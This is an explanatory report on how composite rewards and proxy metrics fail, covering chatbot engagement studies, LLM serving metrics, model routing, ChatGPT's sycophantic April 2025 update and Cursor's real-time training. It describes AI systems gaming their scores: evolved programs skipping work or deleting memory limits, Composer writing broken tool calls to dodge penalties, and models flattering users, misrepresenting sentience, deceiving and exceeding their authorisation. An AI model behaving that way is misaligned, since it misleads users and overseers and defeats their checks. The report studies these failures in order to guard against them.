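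*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such messages. But a reward model like Chai's learns from such correlations, so if declarations of love tend to come before long conversations, it will score them highly, whatever the reason.

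*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared different rewards in simulated dialogues. Rewarding only the length of the user's messages increased signs of distress and led the simulated users to ruminate. A weighted composite of several signals avoided this and raised predicted retention more than twice as much as optimising predicted retention directly. A weighted sum can therefore be safer than any one of its terms. Real people might respond differently.

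### Long chatbot use and wellbeing

It is hard to study whether long chatbot use harms people, because they choose how long to chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. Neither assignment had a detectable effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, though the paper's first version had reported some benefits from voice. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

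Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a bad month could still have made someone both lonelier and more talkative. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial can't show much about people who chat for hours. It also had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

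Loneliness may also cause long sessions. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. In either case, an operator who takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users could be badly wrong.

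Character.AI is another app for talking to fictional characters and companions, so evidence about its users is probably the most relevant to Chai. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of them, and 439 of those again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at first were more likely to still be using them, which a company would normally count as success. Continued heavy use went with less time spent with other people and slightly lower wellbeing. The effects were small, 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, and the study can't establish whether the heavy use or these differences came first.

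The best causal evidence comes from having people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change measurably. Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers had planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 and departed from their original plan for the main analysis, though the planned method gave similar estimates. An effect this small is weak evidence on its own, but it persisted two weeks after the break.

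People who spent more time with AI each day gained no more from the break than lighter users did, which is the most relevant finding for session length. Those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. A thirty-second chatbot exchange can replace such a conversation as easily as a long one can, so penalising long sessions wouldn't necessarily help.

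### What return visits measure

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a goal. It states that the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. This is close to Bing's approach, which aims for more visits but doesn't reward prolonging them. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI measures whether people got what they came for, or how much weight that gets relative to return visits.

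Return visits can also mislead. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a proxy for conversational AI based partly on whether a user returns within six hours. Its developers warn that this signal can't distinguish users who return because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't. They use the proxy to choose which candidates to test live, never to decide what to launch.

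A company can also optimise for retention without putting it in any training reward. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this happens when companies use live tests to choose between updates. If a company keeps choosing the versions that bring people back, the product gradually gets better at bringing them back, whether their reasons for returning are good or bad.

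One trial shows how the bad reasons might work. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. The warmer versions brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

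Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. These people might well keep returning, and a retention metric would count them as satisfied. The trial varied the chatbot's style and kept the session schedule the same, so it isn't evidence about session length.

### When a longer session is a good sign

The case for session length is that people have other things to do, so they tend to stay with what serves them. Some data from recommender systems fit this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared sessions above and below nine cutoffs, from 2 to 38 minutes, and found at every cutoff that people returned sooner after the longer sessions. At the 20-minute cutoff, the typical difference was about 2.7 hours. But keen users probably have longer sessions and return sooner anyway, so the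 longer sessions may not be the cause. The same study found that heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading signal, and that saves and deeper exploration predicted retention better.

Bing's method of splitting a total also helps here:

session length = tasks per session × minutes per task

Suppose a better assistant cuts the time for a task from ten minutes to six. Sessions get longer only if people bring more than 10/6 (about 1.7) times as many tasks. A programmer with a long list of bugs might do that. Someone who only wants to understand one lab result will have a shorter session, so the better assistant will look worse when judged by session length.

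People come to a story, a game or foreign-language practice partly to spend time on it, so a longer session is a reasonable sign of success as long as they can easily stop. Chai's app is harder to judge. Many of its users want entertainment, but a chatbot that plays a friend may also keep lonely or distressed people talking, and an operator can't tell the two groups apart by conversation length. Kirk and colleagues detected a similar difference by repeatedly asking people how much they liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when a conversation ended. An operator could ask a small sample of users the same questions.

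## Cost, latency targets and failure rates in serving systems

Every AI product depends on a serving system, the software that allocates computing power to incoming requests. It controls how many machines run, which requests go first, which are refused when too many arrive and, increasingly, which of several models answers. An extra machine shortens everyone's wait but costs money even when it is idle. When more requests arrive than the machines can handle, answering them all in order makes everyone wait, while refusing some keeps the rest fast but leaves a few people without an answer.

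Cost, speed and failures are much easier to measure than enjoyment or wellbeing, so composite rewards should work well in serving systems, and they often do. When they don't, it is typically because the system improves its score by leaving some of the work undone.

### The reward of a learned resource manager

Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *FIRM*, describe a system that manages web services built from dozens of small programs called microservices. When responses are slow, one model finds the microservice responsible. A reinforcement-learning agent then sets that microservice's limits on five resources: processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth. Its reward is

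r = α·SM·5 + (1 − α)·(sum of use/limit over the five resources)

SM is the target latency divided by the current latency, so a response that takes twice the target time gives 0.5. Use/limit is the fraction of its allocated resources that the microservice uses, and it falls when the agent allocates more than the microservice needs. The first term is multiplied by 5 because the second is a sum of five fractions. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between speed and efficient resource use.

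With invented numbers, a target of 100 milliseconds and α = 0.5, the reward favours a moderate allowance:

| Allowance | Latency | SM | Use/limit, each resource | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 200 ms | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.50 |
| Moderate | 100 ms | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.00 |
| Generous | 100 ms | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.25 |

In tests, FIRM missed its latency targets up to 16 times less often than the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. It also requested 29–62% less processor capacity than the methods it was compared with. Dropped and timed-out requests fell by a factor of up to eight, although the reward has no term for them. Slow responses and dropped requests probably both came from a shortage of some resource, so relieving the shortage reduced both.

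FIRM's agent also couldn't refuse requests, which is part of why its reward is safe. Qiu and colleagues set SM to 1 when no requests arrive. If an engineer reused the reward for an agent that could refuse requests, refusing all of them would earn 5α, the maximum for latency with nothing for resource use. A microservice running at full utilization and ten times its target latency would earn 0.5α + 5(1 − α), which is less whenever α is above about 0.53. Nobody has reported FIRM doing anything like this.

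### Throughput, SLO attainment and goodput

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chatbots display each token as it arrives. Operators therefore set one latency target for the first token and another for the pace of the rest. Three measures are common:

- Throughput is the number of requests the system completes per second, however late.
- SLO attainment is the share of requests that meet their targets.
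- Goodput is the number of completed requests per second that also meet their targets, the definition in CNCF's *Why goodput matters more than throughput for LLM serving* (2026).

Suppose 100 requests arrive in ten seconds. The system refuses 10 and answers 90, 63 of them on time. Throughput is 9 requests per second and goodput is 6.3. SLO attainment is 63% if refused requests count and 70% if they don't. An operator who leaves them out can raise attainment by refusing requests that look slow, and the SLO term in the hypothetical assistant's five-term reward would have the same weakness. Goodput avoids this problem because it counts on-time answers instead of dividing them by the number of attempts. Engineers now build systems such as *JITServe* to maximise goodput, which JITServe measures by counting the tokens in requests that meet their targets.

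### Sending tokens later to meet the target

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, show that a service can meet more of its targets by delivering its answers more slowly when the target limits the gap between one token and the next. Each token's deadline then depends on when the previous token arrived, so sending a token early brings the next deadline forward.

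Suppose the target allows at most 0.2 seconds between tokens. The machine produces ten tokens in half a second, then pauses for a second to read another user's prompt. If it sends each token immediately, the user sees a one-second gap and the request fails. If it buffers the tokens and releases one every 0.2 seconds, some are still in the buffer when the pause ends. The request then passes, even though every token after the first arrives later than if it had been sent immediately.

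The researchers tried this on vLLM, a popular open-source serving system. Buffering made the gaps nearly constant and left throughput unchanged, but didn't reduce the time users spent waiting with nothing to read. The researchers did this as a demonstration and don't report any company doing it.

Wang and colleagues do argue that chunked prefill, a respectable technique, has partly the same effect. It processes a new prompt in pieces and produces other users' tokens in between, which shortens the longest pauses. In the logs they examined, many of the pauses it removed would probably have gone unnoticed, because the user already had text to read. They inferred this from assumed reading speeds of 10 or 20 tokens a second and didn't ask any users. Most people read more slowly than that, so if anything Wang and colleagues underestimate how many pauses go unnoticed.

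A target for the average gap between tokens allows harmless pauses, such as one second after 20 quick tokens, an example in *Tropical* (2026). But *PolyServe* (2025) points out that it also allows a provider to hold tokens back and send them all at once. With an average target of 0.2 seconds, a 100-token answer could begin on time, stop for nearly 20 seconds and then appear in full.

Both papers offer a better alternative, which counts deadlines from the start of the request. Wang and colleagues make token number i due at V·i, where V is the time a user needs to read one token. *PolyServe* adds the time allowed for the first token. Producing a token early then leaves the system more time for the next one and no longer makes the next deadline harder to meet. The provider can still hold every token until it is due, which *PolyServe* counts as an advantage because the machine can serve other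 users in the meantime. Holding tokens doesn't hurt someone who reads at the assumed speed, but someone who only wants to copy a block of code has to wait for it.

### Abandoning requests that are already late

Goodput counts only requests that meet their latency targets. Once a single token is late, finishing the answer adds nothing to the score, while working on another request could. A scheduler that maximises goodput will therefore often abandon the answer partway through. Wang and colleagues call this unacceptable, since users mind a missing answer more than a slow one.

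They derived this from the formula. They didn't run a scheduler that abandons requests, so it remains a prediction about what goodput encourages.

Their replacement, smooth goodput, gives partial credit:

benefit of a request = tokens produced − α·f(longest wait)

smooth goodput = total benefit / time

The longest wait is the largest amount by which any token missed its deadline. The researchers use this rather than the average because finishing quickly doesn't make up for time the user has already lost. The function f turns the wait into a loss of benefit, and α, which they set to 5, controls how much the loss counts.

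Smooth goodput was tested on vLLM by raising the rate of requests to 9 per second, far more than the machine could handle. Throughput rose and then levelled off, which does not by itself indicate a problem. Smooth goodput rose and then fell as people waited longer for their first token. An operator could use the peak to decide how much traffic each machine should take.

Smooth goodput can still reward a system for abandoning late requests if the total leaves those requests out. Suppose f is the number of seconds an answer is late. At α = 5, a 400-token answer has a positive benefit until it is 80 seconds late, but a 20-token answer only until it is 4 seconds late. After that, finishing the answer lowers the total, so the system scores higher by giving up. People whose questions need only short answers would lose them first.

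### What a late answer should cost

Suppose a scheduler's reward is +1 for an answer on time, −0.2 for a late answer and −0.1 for a dropped request. Once a request is late, dropping it scores 0.1 more than answering it, even if the machine has nothing else to do. The policy that maximizes reward therefore drops every late request, although nearly every user would prefer a late answer to none.

The penalties need to rank outcomes as users do, with an on-time answer first, a late answer second and no answer last. Changing the penalty for a dropped request from −0.1 to −0.5 is enough to produce this order. Accounting for how late requests affect the users waiting behind them is harder.

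Suppose the machine answers one request per second, and the target is to answer each request within two seconds of its arrival. A brief fault has left two requests waiting, both already late. Ten new ones then arrive, one per second, followed by a quiet period.

| Policy | On time | Late | Dropped | Score, dropped = −0.1 | Score, dropped = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the late requests | 10 | 0 | 2 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
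| Answer them first | 0 | 12 | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Answer them last | 10 | 2 | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

If the machine answers the late requests first, each new request waits two extra seconds, takes three seconds in total and misses its target, so the number of late answers rises from two to twelve. With the repaired penalty, the best policy is to leave the late requests until the quiet period.

It could also answer one of them first and the other last. The new requests would then take exactly two seconds each, and one delayed user would get an answer ten seconds sooner. The score would still be 9.6, because this reward subtracts the same amount for every late answer. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for each second of lateness would fix that. But dropping a request would then score higher than answering it more than 30 seconds late, so the designers would have to decide how long an answer remains useful.

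If eleven requests arrive for every ten the machine can answer, there may never be a quiet period, and a policy that always leaves late requests until last will leave some in the queue forever. These requests incur no penalty because they are never counted as late or dropped. The reward therefore needs a time-out after which an unanswered request counts as dropped. With a time-out, one request in eleven fails whatever the scheduler does. Refusing that request immediately keeps the other ten on time and scores 9.5. Accepting all eleven eventually makes the ten answers late as well, and scores −2.5. Designing the reward to prevent such refusals would therefore make the service worse for users.

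### Programs that skipped the work

Objectives have been abandoned in a neighbouring field, where AI writes the programs that run computer systems. In evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an evaluator scores each version on test workloads, and the best versions become the starting points for further rewriting.

The method can work very well. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied it to ten problems, including one from serving large models. Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a program has to spread these across processors so that none is overloaded. The score gave equal weight to how even the load was and how fast the program ran. The search found a program that rearranged the experts in 1.51 milliseconds, against 19.5 for an AI laboratory's private version, with a similar balance. (The researchers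 say they struggled to decide how much balance should count relative to speed.)

On the same problem, however, one program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Another program, which planned how to copy data between cloud providers, cut the cost 90% by not sending some of the data. A third deleted the variable that held the processor's memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.

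*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case, in which the task was to order 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, to finish as quickly as possible. The score was 1,000,000/(1 + finishing time).

| Search method | Transactions scheduled by its best program | Finishing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
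| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found the extreme version of the trick, so a researcher who ran the search once would probably have missed it and could have mistaken the flawed score for a sound one.

Leaving failures out of an average creates the same opportunity to game the score. *CORAL* (2026) describes an evaluator for placing models on processors that skipped any test on which a program crashed. A program that crashed on every hard case would have been graded on just the easy ones, though the paper describes this exploit only as a possibility. The researchers gave each skipped test a penalty of 1,000,000, the worst imbalance possible.

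These results all come from simulators, so no users lost requests. But the programs skipped work without being instructed to, which makes the results stronger evidence than a formula of what an optimiser will do when skipping work raises its reward.

The simplest remedy is to check that the program did everything it was supposed to do. Cheng and colleagues also recommend letting the model edit only part of the file, so that it can't change things like the memory limit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate AI agent to read each high-scoring program and exclude suspected exploits from later rounds. None of these methods catches everything. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, reports that exploits remained common even after an agent had reviewed each experiment for known loopholes.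 In one exploit, the program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant.

A program can also do all the work and still get worse on something the score doesn't measure. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs on which 30 evolved programs did worse than the human-written originals. They found 49 weaknesses: 25 much longer running times, 11 cases of higher memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 worse solutions.

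One evolved program for placing models on processors had grown from 45 lines to 456. It scored better on the benchmark but slowed down sharply as the number of processors increased. When a placement program is slow, a service can be left using an old placement after demand has changed. The researchers deliberately looked for bad cases, so the number they found doesn't show how often a real service would meet one. When they penalised these weaknesses during the search, the final programs avoided them, but scores improved less and some programs ended up close to the human version. Part of the original improvement had evidently come from sacrificing qualities that the benchmark didn't measure.

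### Sending requests to cheaper models

A router decides which model should answer each request, so that easy questions don't use up an expensive one. *R2-Router* (2026) chooses the model and spending level with the highest

score = (1 − λ)·quality − λ·cost

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much saving money matters. Take a small model with a quality of 0.80 and a cost of 0.05, and a large one with 0.90 and 0.50 (invented figures). At λ = 0.1 the large model wins by 0.760 to 0.715. At λ = 0.3 the small one wins by 0.545 to 0.480. The choice flips at about 0.18.

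Using cheaper models doesn't always reduce quality. In tests for *LLMRouter* (2026), always using the largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the problems it failed. But which router, the component that picks a model for each query, performed best depended heavily on the weight given to cost. RouterDC ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted, and tenth out of eleven when cost had the most weight.

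The operator knows the cost of an answer almost exactly, but the router has to predict its quality before any model has answered. In R2-Router, a neural network estimates from the request how well each model would do at several levels of spending. Such a network has to learn from graded answers, so its predictions can't be better than the grades.

Mathematics is an easier case because a program can check proofs. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to decide whether an AI system should try again to prove a theorem. The system tries again only if the predicted chance of success is greater than λ times the predicted cost. The proof checker, Lean, then determines whether the attempt worked. A bad prediction can waste money or make the system give up on a provable theorem, but it can't cause a wrong proof to be accepted.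 Most chatbot answers have no such check, and operators often rely on grades from another language model.

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) shows how badly a learned router can do while looking respectable. For 79.3% of the requests in one test set, the right choice was the smallest model. All three versions of the trained router scored about 79.3% by sending nearly everything there. The consequences were worst on questions that need specialist knowledge:

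| Test | Accuracy with the router | Accuracy with a perfect choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 78.7% | 86.6% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 54.1% | about 82.1% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 39.2% | about 83.3% |

The last column is too high a standard, because a perfect chooser benefits from every lucky guess by any model on a multiple-choice question. Even so, 39.2% on medical questions is a poor result for a router that picked the "right" model four times out of five on its own test set. This failure was observed, but it came from unbalanced training examples, not from the router exploiting a reward.

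Routers can also use more tokens than necessary. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) tested routers that chose how much collaboration between models a reasoning problem needed. With a simple fixed rule, the system solved 65.0% of problems and used an average of 28,900 tokens per problem. With a language model as the router, it solved 73.8% but used 71,300, or roughly 480,000 extra tokens for each extra problem solved. The language model chose too little collaboration for 18.0% of problems and too much for 33.3%. Showing it the costs and some examples raised both the share of problems solved and the number of tokens used.

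Operators can see the expense of too much help on the bill, but they learn of too little help only if somebody notices that the answer was wrong. An operator who adjusts λ by looking at the accounts will therefore tend to set it too high.

Picking the highest estimate also favours models that the router has overrated, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the low end of each estimate's likely range. The router would then choose a model estimated at 0.82 and unlikely to be below 0.78 over a small model estimated at 0.85 that could be as low as 0.60. This protects against uncertain predictions, but not against grades that are wrong in the same way every time.

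*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a router could report large savings while its answers get worse in ways the grades miss, such as factual accuracy on obscure subjects. The paper has no measurements to support this prediction, but it is plausible because a language model that grades answers may not know the obscure facts either. The paper recommends checking the router's choices against grades for the specific task, ideally from people, before trusting the reported savings.

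Those checks also cost money. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) includes the price of graded examples when it calculates how soon a router recovers its cost. When the target was only 90% or 92.5% of the best single model's quality, many routers reached the same lowest running cost and differed mainly in how much they had spent on grades. An operator with a loose target therefore has a financial reason to buy fewer grades, but one who does will know less about the cheap answers.

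Savings per request can also be misleading. If each request to a cheap model costs one cent and a user has to ask four times, the conversation costs four cents, more than a single three-cent answer from a better model, even though the average cost per request is lower. Bing's bug similarly raised its query count by making users repeat searches. An operator would have to measure the cost per solved problem to see the difference.

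When the cheap model fails, the router must either send its requests to a more expensive model or return an error. *Smart Model Routing* advises operators to make this choice deliberately, because returning errors keeps costs predictable but reduces availability. If the composite reward counts only the cost and quality of the answers that users receive, an error adds no cost and does not lower measured quality, so the reward does not favor using the more expensive model.

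## Learning from live users: ChatGPT's April 2025 update and Cursor's coding agent

Grading an AI system's answers is expensive, but users provide some grades for free when they click a thumbs-up button, complain, or keep code that an agent wrote. OpenAI and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, have both turned these reactions into training rewards. OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users. Cursor's model learned two ways to avoid penalties by leaving work undone.

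### How a new signal weakened an old one

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them far too readily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that when someone jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI's main account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new version also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive decisions.

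OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, several reward signals rate the response, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. It publishes neither the weights nor the formula, though its description suggests a weighted sum.

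The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the primary signal has a weight of 1 and each new signal has a weight of 0.2.

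| Answer | Primary signal | Each new signal | Total with no new signals | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.20 higher than the flattering one. Each new signal scores the flattering answer 0.40 higher, or 0.08 after weighting. It therefore takes three new signals, totalling 0.24, to outweigh the primary signal. The designers would then have to raise the primary weight above 1.2 to keep the frank answer ahead.

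OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. Its early assessment is that changes that looked beneficial individually may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. But only one of the changes it names was a reward signal, so memory and fresher data would have had to contribute in some other way.

Some training methods dilute the primary signal further by rescaling the total reward to keep its typical spread constant. If the new signals together vary as much as the primary signal, and independently of it, adding them increases the spread by a factor of 1.41. After rescaling, a given drop in the primary signal counts only 71% as much as before. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its method does this.

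The company also doesn't describe its primary signal, and it mentions no separate penalty for sycophancy. If there was no such penalty, low sycophancy was a side effect of rewarding something else, and nobody could have told from a list of the weights that a new term put it at risk.

### How sure OpenAI is about the cause

OpenAI hedges most of this explanation. It writes that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. It hasn't published an experiment that removes one change at a time, which would be needed to separate the causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from teams inside the company, who found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

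OpenAI's two public accounts of the update also differ slightly. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days before the longer one and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as part of the company's usual training, while the later account presents them as an addition. Perhaps OpenAI had already used this feedback, but in another way or with less weight.

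The new thumbs signal is unlikely to be the whole cause. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was also too sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If the thumbs signal really was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

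A designer might keep only the thumbs-down clicks, since they usually mean that something went wrong. This would stop rewarding flattery directly, but it would still penalise frankness, because some people click thumbs-down when they learn that their plan is bad.

### Why the tests approved the update

Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups within a small share of users and comparing the results. A version called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

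| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions | HH was among the top scorers |
| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Something was off |

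None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Its rival Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

The A/B test couldn't make up for the gap because it relied partly on the same feedback as the training. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-up clicks will do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved. Agreement between the reward and the test was therefore much weaker evidence that the model had improved than agreement between two independent measures would have been.

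Averages also hide harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average whatever happened to them. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same share is several hundred thousand people.

Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. A team called Model Behavior, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers found the model slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the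 update.

Complaints began immediately. OpenAI watched the results for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours.

### Blocking a launch

OpenAI then promised to let behavioural problems stop a launch. These include hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality. A proxy measurement or the testers' judgement can be enough to stop a launch, even if the A/B test looks good. The company had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

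A launch block works like a guardrail metric, so a model that is too sycophantic can't launch, however much users approve of it. But the block applies only to finished models and doesn't change the training reward. If the reward still favours flattery, training will keep producing models that should fail. Suppose a sycophancy test mistakenly passes 5% of bad models. If a team submits 20 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

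People also have to enforce the block when they lose something by doing so. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. A goal like that makes it harder to block a model that users keep coming back to.

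In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards. In Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, says the model had improved on "model laziness" but wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

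These traits may be hard to separate, because an agent that keeps trying after a setback finishes more tasks but may also keep trying after it reaches a limit it should respect. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A weighted sum could easily have ranked such a model above its predecessor, but OpenAI judged the weaknesses separately and did not accept them in exchange for greater persistence.

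The decision can't be credited to the 2025 promise alone. OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure, and the week before it had paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions. But launch blocks were clearly more than a promise by then. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, that can block even internal use.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

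Cursor updates Composer, its coding model, far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had five major updates in its first year. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that companies mostly train coding agents in simulated environments. A simulator can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but not the person who instructs the agent, so Cursor also trains on real sessions.

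In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs automated tests on it and releases it if they show no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because feedback on an old version is a poorer guide to the current one, and training on it increases the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

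Cursor reports these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, so nobody needed weights to decide which version was better on them. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, which makes it hard to judge the two smaller changes.

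### Broken tool calls

An agent like Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had written an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example earned no negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for trying is

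p·(+1) + (1 − p)·(−1) = 2p − 1

This is below 0 whenever p is less than 50%, so on those tasks a broken call earns a higher reward than a genuine attempt. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, which gives them −1 in this illustration.

| Chance of success | Expected reward for trying | Broken call before the repair | Broken call after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
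| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

After the repair, trying is better whenever the agent has any chance at all.

The exploit would have made the training figures look better. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each success and −1 for each failure on 70 easy tasks, with a 90% chance of success, and 30 hard ones, with a 20% chance. If it tries everything, it solves 69 tasks on average and earns a mean reward of 0.38. If it breaks its calls on the hard tasks, those examples are dropped, and it solves only 63 tasks but its mean reward rises to 0.80. CORAL's developers had foreseen the same weakness in an evaluator that skipped crashed programs, and a model at Cursor found it in a live product.

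Counting a discarded example as 0 is a simplification, since training can't reinforce a broken call that has been discarded. Broken calls become more common because each recorded failure makes honest attempts less likely, which makes everything else the model might do more likely.

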